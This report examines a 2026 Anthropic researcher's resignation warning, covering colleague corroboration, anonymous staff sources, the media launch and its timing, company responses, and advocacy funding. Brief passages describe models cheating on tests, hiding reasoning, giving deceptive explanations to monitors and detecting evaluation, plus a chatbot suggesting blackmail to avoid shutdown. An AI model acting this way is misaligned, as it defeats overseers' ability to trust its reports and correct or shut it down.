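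The letter is still an insider warning, because its signatories told the public that their industry might lose control of what it builds. Executives' signatures make that warning harder to dismiss as the complaint of a few unhappy junior employees. They would also make it harder for those executives' companies to argue, after an accident, that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Hubinger, Marks and Benton

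Jacob Coxon signed the July letter while he worked at Anthropic, as did his colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks. Six weeks later, Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger and Marks supported him on X in far blunter language than the letter's.

Hubinger, the alignment science lead, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quoted his view that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one.

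Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself, not the company. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned about this. He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would get ahead. He also said researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour, and pointed to the recent cases in which models had hacked their way out of tests.

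Coxon's harshest charge was that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly". Neither colleague is reported to have repeated it, and Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is trying its best suggests he disagrees. They did confirm that insiders fear extinction, that the technical problem remains unsolved and, in Marks's case, that competition keeps companies going. Neither man backed Coxon's separate claim that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, though they were not best placed to judge that.

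Their statements differ in value as evidence. Hubinger's 10% is a personal forecast and not an unusual one. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's statement that there is no plan is much stronger evidence, because finding one is part of his job, he would know if Anthropic had one, and the admission is embarrassing for his own field. Marks's remark about senior employees rests on his impression, and nobody has published a survey that would test it.

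Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, described Benton as an Anthropic safety researcher, but he had already left for METR. His knowledge of Anthropic was only days or weeks out of date, so he could judge the account about as well as the others could. However, he no longer had a job at Anthropic to lose, and only two of the three were current staff.

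### Anonymous accounts in the press

Some current employees have talked to reporters instead. In August, one unnamed source told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). On 24 November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* cited more than two dozen sources.

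They described worries that were in neither letter. Many employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two technical concerns. One is that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for passing tests, can teach them to cheat on those tests. The other is that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and the most advanced ones reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

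Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* adds that several workers doubted how seriously management took safety. The sources did not have to agree on wording, so Axios could report their disagreement.

In their published replies, the companies did not deny that their staff were worried. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

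Anonymity limits what readers can learn about sources. Axios described its sources as familiar with internal discussions, so they may not all have been employees, and readers cannot tell how many had worked with the models themselves. Nor can anyone ask them further questions. Representative Greg Casar said in response to the story that Americans deserve "to hear directly from these employees", but Congress would first have to find people willing to give their names.

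### Comparing letters, colleagues and anonymous sources

Whether any of these outweighs a single resignation depends on the claim. A letter with more than 1,300 signatures is better evidence than one departure of how widely people in the industry share a fear, but it is worse evidence of how strongly any of them hold it, because signing took a few minutes and Coxon gave up his job. For a fact about one company, a named employee with direct responsibility can be a better source than a thousand signatories who have never worked there.

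Signing a letter with many colleagues gives employees some protection. OpenAI could hardly dismiss 330 employees for agreeing with its chief scientist. But that protection doesn't cover anything else they do. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all signed the July letter, and OpenAI fired all three within about two months, for reasons it says were unrelated to speaking out. Many Anthropic employees signed anonymously even though their chief executive's name was at the top of the list. They may have been more worried about future employers or strangers online than about Anthropic.

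Hubinger and Marks did not have the protection of a large group, but agreeing with Coxon was less risky at Anthropic than it might be elsewhere because the company's leaders had themselves talked about the dangers of AI. Axios' sources relied on reporters to keep their identities secret, and OpenAI's leak investigation in September gave them good reason to worry about being identified.

All these warnings also come from an unrepresentative group. People who already worry about AI are more likely to choose safety work, sign a letter about AI and answer a reporter's call. Nanda, Ziegler and William Saunders signed both letters, and Coxon, Hubinger and Marks signed the July letter before writing their posts, so adding up the letters and posts would count these people twice.

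Signatures on a joint letter are not separate observations, because colleagues see the same internal test results and everyone in the industry read about Hugging Face. The July signatories' evidence is partly independent because they work for rivals that hide their unreleased models from one another. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that such strong agreement was striking in an industry with so many "bitter rivalries". If staff at Google and Anthropic have each watched their own models take over research work, they have partly separate grounds for the same fear.

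Hubinger's reply to Coxon is a smaller but clearer case of corroboration. Coxon had worked on pretraining and could describe the race to build stronger models, but he was not responsible for making them safe. Hubinger was much closer to the safety work, and he confirmed that Anthropic did not yet know how to make superintelligence safe.

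## How was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made public?

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became public on the evening of 8 September 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him and he posted a seven-part thread on X at about the same time. More interviews followed the next day. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an article for corporate press officers, calls the combination of interview and thread a "hybrid launch" because it gave the story a first-person statement and a newspaper's backing on the same day.

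### How a prepared launch works

If an employee with few followers simply posts her reasons for resigning, reporters may not notice. In a prepared launch, she talks to a journalist before posting, which press officers call pre-briefing. She can brief several outlets or offer one an exclusive, which lets it publish the story first.

The reporter gets a story that competitors lack, and time to confirm the source's job, ask awkward questions and seek other views. The source can expect a longer and more prominent article than a newspaper would give to a post that everyone has already read. Readers get an account that has been professionally checked, though by only one newsroom.

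Under an embargo, unlike an exclusive, which gives one outlet the right to publish first, a journalist agrees not to publish before a set time, usually in return for early access to a person or a document. Scientific journals routinely use embargoes so that reporters can read a complicated paper before they write about it. The agreement depends mostly on trust, and a reporter who breaks it may not hear from that source again. For someone who is resigning, an embargo keeps the news from reaching her employer before she has handed in her notice. Readers seldom learn about the embargo, so they may mistake an article finished hours earlier for a quick reaction to events.

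An employee who publishes their own statement at the same hour as a newspaper article controls the statement's wording. The newspaper chooses which of the employee's sentences to print and may put them behind a paywall, but anyone can read and share a post. Other reporters can quote the post without an interview, and readers can compare it with the article.

Interviews booked for the next day keep the story in the news and give outlets that missed the exclusive their own material. Readers also hear the employee answer questions she did not choose. She has the least control at this stage, because an interviewer can ask about her shares, her friends or the weakest part of her argument.

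The company has little time to respond. Reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish an accusation, but the source would often prefer them to ask late, because an employer with a day's warning could announce the departure in its own words or brief other journalists. If it has only an hour, its press office has to find out what the employee worked on, ask lawyers what it can say about that person, and get executives to agree on a reply. It may also have to answer a personal statement it has not read, and by the next morning interviews may contain new claims.

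How unfair this is depends on the accusation. A company accused of skipping a safety test needs time to find its records, and readers lose information if it doesn't get that time. Coxon's accusation was about joining a reckless race. A company already knows its own position on that, and AI companies had been answering versions of the accusation for years.

### What Coxon wrote

In his opening post, Coxon wrote that he had resigned that day after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reprinted all seven posts. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* printed most of them in slightly different words with the same meaning.

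He began by predicting that there would soon be "superhuman systems" that could hack anything, transform any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources. Most headlines used the claim in his next post, that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but told him privately that they were afraid.

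Coxon then addressed the obvious objection that people who believed this would stop. He thought many at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that should not start on a private company's Slack. Trying to solve alignment in a hurry, he argued, would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better course.

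In his last two posts, Coxon discussed what to do. He was optimistic about coordination, and thought "warning shots" such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. But he said preventing a global race might take a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking researchers at AI companies whether they really wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and suggested they could instead use the moment to call for different conditions.

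The thread contained no documents and revealed no hidden incident. OpenAI had already disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. The only inside information Coxon gave was his account of what colleagues said in private, and he did not name or quote them. Gizmodo described his message as "not-at-all breaking news" in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

The Journal's story, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in full, had a little more detail. Coxon told its reporter, Amrith Ramkumar, that many colleagues now used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame", and that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He also described a Slack channel where Anthropic's staff discuss their models' powerful capabilities. He found it "kind of insane" that such work happened on engineers' laptops in San Francisco instead of in a desert bunker, like the Manhattan Project. These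 details gave readers some sense of life inside the company but were not evidence of wrongdoing.

Coxon was also kinder to Anthropic in interviews than in the thread. He told Ramkumar that he had found its safety efforts earnest. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he replied, "No, not yet", according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter highly critical of the launch. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player".

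That is hard to reconcile with "neither company is acting responsibly" if the charge is about safety procedures, but according to the Journal, Coxon's objection was broader. He believed that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. On that view, even the most careful company in the race is acting irresponsibly by taking part. Someone who read only the opening post could easily have concluded, wrongly, that he had seen Anthropic break its own rules.

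### From Tuesday evening to Saturday

The exact times for Tuesday evening come from Amuse on X. The Wednesday times are printed on three articles: Nolan's report in Fortune; Booth's (2026) interview for TIME, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*; and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press story on the PBS website, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

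| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 September | Coxon resigns and talks to the Journal |
| 7:46 pm (disputed) | The Journal's exclusive appears |
| 8:04 pm | Coxon posts his thread |
| By about 8:20 pm | Three AI safety advocates repost it |
| 9:27 pm | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that Coxon is correct |
| Wednesday 9 September, 10:35 am | Fortune publishes its report |
| By about noon | A US senator and a governor have cited the thread |
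| 4:21 pm | TIME publishes its interview with Coxon |
| 5:23 pm | PBS posts the Associated Press story, with no reply from either company |
| Wednesday, hour not reported | Coxon tells Axios that he left before his shares vested |
| By Thursday 10 September | WIRED's interview is out |
| Saturday 12 September | The *All-In* podcast discusses the launch, and Dario Amodei publishes an essay on slowing AI development |

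Colleagues backed Coxon so quickly that by Wednesday Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) was reporting that three Anthropic researchers had gone public the night before.

Coxon added something new in each interview. He told Axios that models now know when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. On CNN he made an important qualification that was missing from the thread. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told Anderson Cooper, "Right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale.

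Interviewers also raised subjects he might not have chosen. He told TIME that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because the chief executives say similar things in public. He later told the Journal, about a week after he resigned, that he was "definitely a doomer" if the word meant someone who thinks people will die unless they change course. That interview appears in *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Journal profile republished by Hindustan Times.

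On Fox News, Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties, and Coxon answered, "Not at all". The news site Pirate Wires disputes that answer in an investigation, from which Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* took the exchange. The Asianet article gives no date for the interview, so it may have taken place after 12 September.

Huamani reported that Coxon had not responded to the Associated Press. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who ran AI and crypto policy in the Trump White House until March, said on *All-In* that Coxon had asked to appear on the podcast and then cancelled that morning. Sacks suspected that Coxon had realised the questions would be tough.

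Politicians from both parties responded on Wednesday. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would pursue legislation to pause advanced AI development, and the Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI, according to ContentGrip. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called the incentives that drive AI companies one of the "defining political questions of our time".

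Some of these politicians had made up their minds before Coxon resigned. The week before, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed banning superintelligence permanently and pausing model development until a regulator had written new rules. At about the same time as the thread, Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Ramkumar said that people on the left and right had called for regulation that day but agreed on little about what it should be.

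### Was the Journal 18 minutes early?

Sacks's suspicions rested partly on timing. According to Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026), a French translation of Sacks's remarks, he described the launch as an orchestrated operation. He said the Journal's article had gone online minutes before the thread, which he took to mean that the newspaper had received the story under embargo and somebody had got the publication time wrong. Amuse on X reported that the article went online at 7:46 pm, 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and also concluded that the Journal had published early by accident.

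Nobody seems able to confirm now when the Journal article first appeared. The French magazine L'ADN traced the claim that it preceded the thread to an acquaintance of Sacks who reportedly saw the article online. The magazine also noted that the Journal has since updated the page, as newspapers often do. L'ADN's own account says the article appeared a few hours after the thread. An archived copy of the page, or a dated post linking to it, could still show which came first.

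Even without the 18 minutes, there is good evidence that the Journal knew in advance. PBS's presenter said that Ramkumar had spoken exclusively to Coxon on Tuesday, and Ramkumar did not correct him. Gizmodo also reported that Coxon gave the Journal its exclusive before he posted. The text that To Vima republished neither quotes nor mentions the thread, as one would expect if it was written before the thread existed. An article timed at 7:46 pm would therefore confirm what is already fairly clear, that Coxon or someone acting for him had briefed a reporter beforehand.

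If the Journal's story appeared before Coxon's post, that would not show that anyone had made a mistake. An outlet with an exclusive often expects to publish first, so the Journal may have published as planned. Coxon may also have posted later than he intended. Neither he nor the Journal is reported to have confirmed an embargo.

The 18-minute gap would not show who planned the launch, because it would look the same whether Coxon had emailed Ramkumar himself, a friend had introduced them, or a publicity firm had organised everything. In the Journal's later profile, Coxon said that he decided alone to leave the industry and then sought advice from friends and people who work on AI safety. Others may therefore have helped with the launch, but not necessarily with the decision to resign.

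Sacks was also suspicious because, he argued, the Journal would not normally give this treatment to a low- or mid-level employee who had been at the company for about three months. That is a fair point, but the story was clearly newsworthy without any orchestration. Coxon had trained models at both of the leading companies, and the Journal described him as one of the first people to leave Anthropic over fears about AI safety. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $2 trillion, partly on its reputation for responsible development.

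Companies and their critics both routinely brief reporters in advance. According to the Journal's story, OpenAI had told reporters the week before that its latest model amounted to artificial general intelligence. Readers may still want to know when a newspaper has agreed on a publication time with its source, because the agreement affects what they read and when. But such an embargo is weak evidence that a warning is insincere, and it has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

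### How many people saw the thread?

Coxon's post had nearly 76 million views overnight, according to ContentGrip, which cited the entertainment news site Deadline. Axios reported more than 115 million on Wednesday, and Amuse on X counted more than 123 million within 24 hours. The total later passed 170 million, according to Asianet Newsable. If these figures are right, more than 70% of the views came in the first day, and the count rose much more slowly afterward.

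Some reports treated the number of views as the number of people or accounts reached. Huamani wrote that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg wrote of over 100 million accounts. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one user can add several. The number of people was certainly lower than the number of views, but nobody outside X can work out how much lower.

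L'ADN's figure is also wrong. The magazine wrote that the message had drawn more than 150 million views in a few hours, but the count was 123 million after a full day. The mistake matters because the magazine was explaining why some people found the thread's spread suspicious, and views actually rose more slowly than it reported, though still very fast.

Most reports also do not specify which post they counted. X shows a separate figure for each post in a thread, and the first post normally has the largest. Coxon's sentence about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade was in the third post. If the widely reported totals are for the first post, many of the people counted may have seen only that a researcher had resigned and that he thought two companies were gambling with their lives.

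### How did Anthropic and OpenAI respond?

The Journal reported that Anthropic "didn't immediately comment." Nobody has reported when Ramkumar contacted the company or how long it had to reply, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had too little time or chose to say nothing. By late Wednesday afternoon, the embargo no longer explained the silence, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had immediately responded to Huamani's requests for comment. HuffPost did not get a reply from Anthropic either.

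Anthropic may have had legal reasons for caution. A company preparing to sell shares to the public enters a "quiet period" in which regulators restrict statements that could influence investors. L'ADN notes that this makes every public remark by an executive or safety lead risky, but does not report that the rules delayed Anthropic's reply.

While Anthropic was silent, NDTV printed Hubinger's post under the heading "Anthropic's Response", even though he had written it on his personal account and presented the chance of extinction as his own view. Readers could have concluded that Anthropic officially agreed with Coxon, who had just accused it of irresponsibility.

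A spokesperson later said that Anthropic had long been open about AI's promise and dangers and was putting strong safeguards into its models, according to ContentGrip. The statement did not address Coxon's main argument, that good safeguards at one company cannot make a race safe.

ContentGrip advises companies to approve short statements in advance on the subjects where they are most exposed, and to answer the claim instead of attacking the person's motives. Anthropic appears to have avoided attacking Coxon's motives. On Wednesday he told Axios about the shares he had given up, which would have discredited any suggestion that he was after money.

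OpenAI does not seem to have publicly replied directly to the thread in those first days, although Coxon had criticised OpenAI more harshly than he had criticised Anthropic. It could have pointed to a blog post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for a coordinated slowdown two days before Coxon resigned.

Amodei's essay on Saturday, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was much closer to an answer. He wrote that AI might be improving too fast for companies to understand and control their own systems, called for slower progress, and proposed giving independent evaluators continuous access to Anthropic's work. L'ADN asked whether this was a sincere reply to Coxon or an attempt to regain control of the story. It may have been neither, since companies usually need more than four days to agree on a proposal to give outsiders this kind of access.

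## What do advocacy organisations and publicity firms do for a warning?

After Jacob Coxon resigned, the friends and AI safety people who had advised him quickly amplified what he said, according to the Hindustan Times profile. Insiders have good reason to want such help, because a researcher who trains language models may never have dealt with whistleblower lawyers, television producers or senators' aides, and may have to deal with all three within days of a successful warning.

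Outside organisations offer five services: legal and security advice, publicity, amplification, turning a warning into a demand for new laws, and compiling scattered testimony into one record. A lawyer works for the insider, but an organisation that amplifies a warning or builds a campaign on it works for its own cause and does not need the insider's permission.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, used most of these services in 2021. Before leaving the company that May, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and staff discussions. She shared them with Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter who had contacted her months earlier. She also went to Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit legal organisation, whose lawyers filed complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook had misled investors.

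On 13 September the Journal began a series called "The Facebook Files" without naming Haugen. According to an internal slide quoted in one article, Facebook's Instagram app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and it published the slides with its own notes. Readers could compare the two accounts because Haugen, unlike Coxon, had supplied documents.

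Haugen revealed her identity on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Her lawyers had given Congress redacted copies of the documents. A group of 17 American news organisations obtained them too, which gave the Journal's competitors material of their own. Most of the group's stories appeared on 25 October.

Bill Burton, a former spokesman for Barack Obama, handled Frances Haugen's American publicity. Politico reported in October 2021 that Luminate, a philanthropic organisation founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, was handling her press and government relations in Europe. Omidyar's foundation had also given Whistleblower Aid $150,000 the year before. Haugen told the New York Times that she had accepted money from Omidyar's groups only for travel and similar costs, and could support herself because she had bought cryptocurrency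 at the right time.

Haugen differed from one of her backers on how to regulate Facebook. In 2020 the Omidyar Network had published a detailed legal case for antitrust action against the company, but she told senators that she opposed breaking it up and wanted more outside oversight of it. AIWI credits her testimony with shaping online safety laws in the EU and Britain.

### Legal and security advice

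No AI insider has yet made a disclosure as large as Haugen's, but employees of frontier companies can now get specialised help before deciding whether to say anything. AIWI offers a service called Third Opinion for employees who are unsure whether something is dangerous. The employee sends an anonymous question that contains no confidential information. AIWI finds independent experts to answer it and passes back their answers through an encrypted tool.

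Asking experts a question that leaves out confidential details could stop a false alarm. An engineer who has misread a test result may learn that it is harmless without accusing anyone or breaking a contract. But the experts can judge only what they are told, and the missing details may be what makes the result alarming.

If the employee is still worried, AIWI refers them to lawyers who specialise in whistleblowing. What a client tells a lawyer is generally privileged, meaning a court cannot normally force either of them to reveal it. A conversation with a campaigner or a friend usually lacks this protection. AIWI also lists three organisations that provide free lawyers or financial help, some of which support people who have not yet spoken up.

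AIWI says most insiders ask for help far too late. A lawyer hired after a resignation post is published can still defend the client, but can't change what the post says. AIWI found evidence of legal support for only three of the six named technology whistleblowers it studied, though it thinks the true share is higher.

Security advice covers phones, work computers and the traces left by leaks. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes a February 2026 report in The Information that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly gave it news articles containing leaked information, and it identified who had access to that information. An employee who hides their name from a journalist may still be easy to find if they copy a file that only a few people can open.

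Psst.org, another non-profit, tries to help people who do not want to go first. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, an insider can deposit even a small piece of information in Psst.org's "digital safe" and get free legal support without becoming a full whistleblower. This could work well for employees at AI companies, because several of them may each have noticed part of a problem that none could prove alone.

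Even good legal help cannot undo all the damage. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla and later won two legal cases against it. He received about £10,000, but AIWI reports that he is still unemployed.

The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode with AIWI's Karl Koch, *What happens when insiders sound the alarm on AI*, carries a disclaimer that AIWI does not request or encourage whistleblowing. AIWI does campaign for better legal protection for whistleblowers. In *AI Whistleblowing Law* (July 2026), Ganz and Koch recommended what such laws should cover, including who should qualify for protection and which channels they should be able to use. AIWI's policy goal is so close to the interests of the people it advises, whereas an organisation that wanted to halt AI development would have more reason to prefer a dramatic disclosure to a cautious one.

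### Publicity

Publicists decide which outlets to approach, book interviews and prepare a client for hostile questions. Burton did this work for Haugen, and Asianet Newsable reported that the firm DEY. arranged media appearances for Coxon. An insider with a strong story may attract attention without a publicist, but could easily need one to handle 50 interview requests in a morning.

Advocacy organisations also pay for publicity about AI risk in general, which makes audiences more receptive to later warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the videos ControlAI, a British non-profit, posted on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow sponsored by ControlAI drew 1.8 million.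 The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

An organisation can pay for a video without persuading the person who makes it. Hank Green, whose company makes SciShow, told the newspaper that he took all views on AI seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

Some former insiders have made communication part of their work. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic's security team in 2022 and later founded the non-profit Palisade Research to study how AI could escape human control. He came to think there was plenty of such research but too few people explaining it to the public, so he began appearing in videos, including one with Senator Bernie Sanders.

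Publicity can also change a claim. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told creators at an event in Berkeley that one of his videos had flopped at first. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video got 10 million views. The new title had some basis in Anthropic's paper, but it emphasised a minor detail from deep in the text because that detail attracted more viewers. Publicity could easily shift the emphasis of an insider's careful forecast in the same way.

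### Who first reposted Coxon's thread?

People with few followers depend most on others to spread their warnings. Coxon's X account had almost no history, so he needed people with larger audiences to notice his thread. Three did almost at once: Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode; Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project. Encode and the AI Policy Network work on AI legislation, and the AI Futures Project publishes forecasts.

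The times come from Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates non-profits and their donors. Amuse on X reports his finding that two of the three had quoted the thread within 10 minutes and all three within 15. Max Nadeau was the fourteenth person to quote it, after about 27 minutes. Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, identifies him as a programme officer for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field.

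Thayer called the thread the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation". The times are consistent with that, but also with a much simpler explanation. Coxon had asked AI safety people for advice, so some of them may have known he was about to post. Others could have seen the Journal's article, if it was already online, or a message in a group chat. Neither outlet that reported Thayer's times presented a message asking any of the three to post.

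The early reposts also made the thread more credible. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over similar fears, and his interview with Joe Rogan, one of America's most popular podcasters, was circulating at the time. His support gave readers a reason to take a stranger's account seriously. But three advocates could not have produced the thread's enormous audience by themselves. Most of it must have come from later reposts, X's recommendations and news coverage, though no published data shows how much each contributed.

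### Who funds these organisations?

Amuse on X argues that those amplifying the warning are financially connected to Anthropic through Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Anthropic confirms that Tallinn led its first funding round, for $124 million in 2021, and that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. Tallinn also funds AI safety groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

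The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the recommended amounts, some of which might not become grants. A matching pledge pays out only if the organisation raises money from other donors.

| Organisation | Connection to insider warnings | Recommended in 2025 | Matching pledge within that sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Led by Daniel Kokotajlo | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
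| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs LessWrong, where Kokotajlo wrote about OpenAI's exit terms | $1,311,000 | $500,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Publishes Transformer | $783,000 | $200,000 |
| METR | Evaluates AI models; employs Joe Benton | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| Encode | Employs Nathan Calvin | $516,000 | None |
| OAISIS | AIWI's former name | $251,000 | None |

Amuse on X therefore has the right sums for Encode and the AI Futures Project, although about a quarter of the AI Futures Project's sum was conditional. Its third example, $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute, is weaker because Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network, which does not appear in the announcement. He did co-found the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for which the fund recommended $572,000.

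In 2025 twelve evaluators helped Tallinn choose the recipients by estimating how much good extra money would do at each organisation. The fund's software combined their estimates, giving each evaluator the weight Tallinn had chosen, and Tallinn could then adjust the final sums. A panel of three evaluators, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, was responsible for all but $12,000 of the sum recommended for Encode.

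Encode names the fund among its supporters and says it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies. The fund's money does not break that rule, because Tallinn is an investor in Anthropic, not an executive. The rule therefore still allows some financial ties to AI companies.

Moskovitz is connected through Good Ventures, the foundation he started with Cari Tuna. According to the OECD's *Good Ventures Foundation*, the foundation has no full-time staff and makes grants on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Nadeau, the fourteenth person to quote the thread, therefore works for the organisation that advises Moskovitz's foundation.

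Coxon himself once received a research scholarship of $20,159 from Good Ventures, according to the foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its tax return for July 2022 to June 2023. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, gave the same figure but called it "online gossip" because he wrongly thought the records were no longer public. The return also lists $114,050 from the same programme for a Nathan Calvin, but nothing in it confirms that he is Encode's lawyer.

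The scholarship probably came from a programme described in Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*. Open Philanthropy recommended about $4.8 million over two years for early-career people to work or study in ways that might improve the long-term future. Coxon's share would have been about 0.4% of that.

Goertzel, an AI researcher who thinks fears of extinction are overblown, sees a longer plan. He points out that Coxon belonged to circles close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a leading danger. 80,000 Hours, one of the movement's organisations, has encouraged people to join AI companies and change them from within. Goertzel thinks Coxon was a committed "doomer" before he worked on AI.

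The scholarship supports the modest claim that Coxon had contact with the movement before he joined OpenAI in 2023. The rest of the account fits his career less well. A former colleague described him to the Journal as a "normal researcher", and a friend recalled trying and failing to convince him that pretraining might be dangerous and that he should leave it. Someone sent to reform AI companies from within would more likely have taken the safety job his friend wanted for him.

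### What shared funding can show

People who share a funder are more likely to know one another, attend the same events and hear news early. The funding also pays for staff with time to respond to warnings. Calvin and Kokotajlo belong to a small, well-connected community, so their support for Coxon is weaker evidence than support from two strangers would be.

The grants do not show that Tallinn knew about the thread, and Amuse on X concedes that no document shows him directing a post. Donors tend to choose organisations that already agree with them. Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit terms in 2024, so a grant to the organisation he later led cannot explain his views.

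Taking Tallinn's money does not set an organisation apart either. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counted 89 organisations in that year's round, which totalled about $34 million. They included the RAND Corporation and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. If the fund's money discredited every recipient, it would discredit much of the independent research and journalism that outsiders use to check AI companies.

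It is unclear whether Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, would gain or lose financially from Coxon's warning. Coxon accused Anthropic of recklessness just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the bad publicity could hurt investors. But Amuse on X argues that strict regulation could benefit Anthropic, because smaller rivals and open-source projects would find it harder to comply. Tallinn did not respond to The Philadelphia Inquirer's request for comment, and grant records cannot establish his motive.

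Organisations with related funding also disagree with one another. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* found that ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its published strategy to criticising Open Philanthropy. Transformer disclosed in the same article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Such disclosures are easy to make and let readers decide how much to allow for a funder's influence.

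### Turning a warning into a legislative demand

Coxon's thread mostly addressed his own industry, but Public Citizen, an American consumer group, used his resignation to address Congress.

Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* quotes J.B. Branch, who directs the group's federal work on AI. Branch argued that voluntary pauses were not enough and that the United States lacked comprehensive federal regulation, safety standards for AI companies, and an agency able to investigate serious incidents. Legislators can act on specific gaps like these much more easily than on a fear of superintelligence.

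The statement also went further than Coxon had. Branch said AI companies had "covered up" security incidents, but Coxon's main example was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself had disclosed. Branch urged people to believe "the researchers and whistleblowers", a label Coxon rejects. He also said the only protections in the country were "completely voluntary", but California's SB 53, a binding law, had been in force for eight months.

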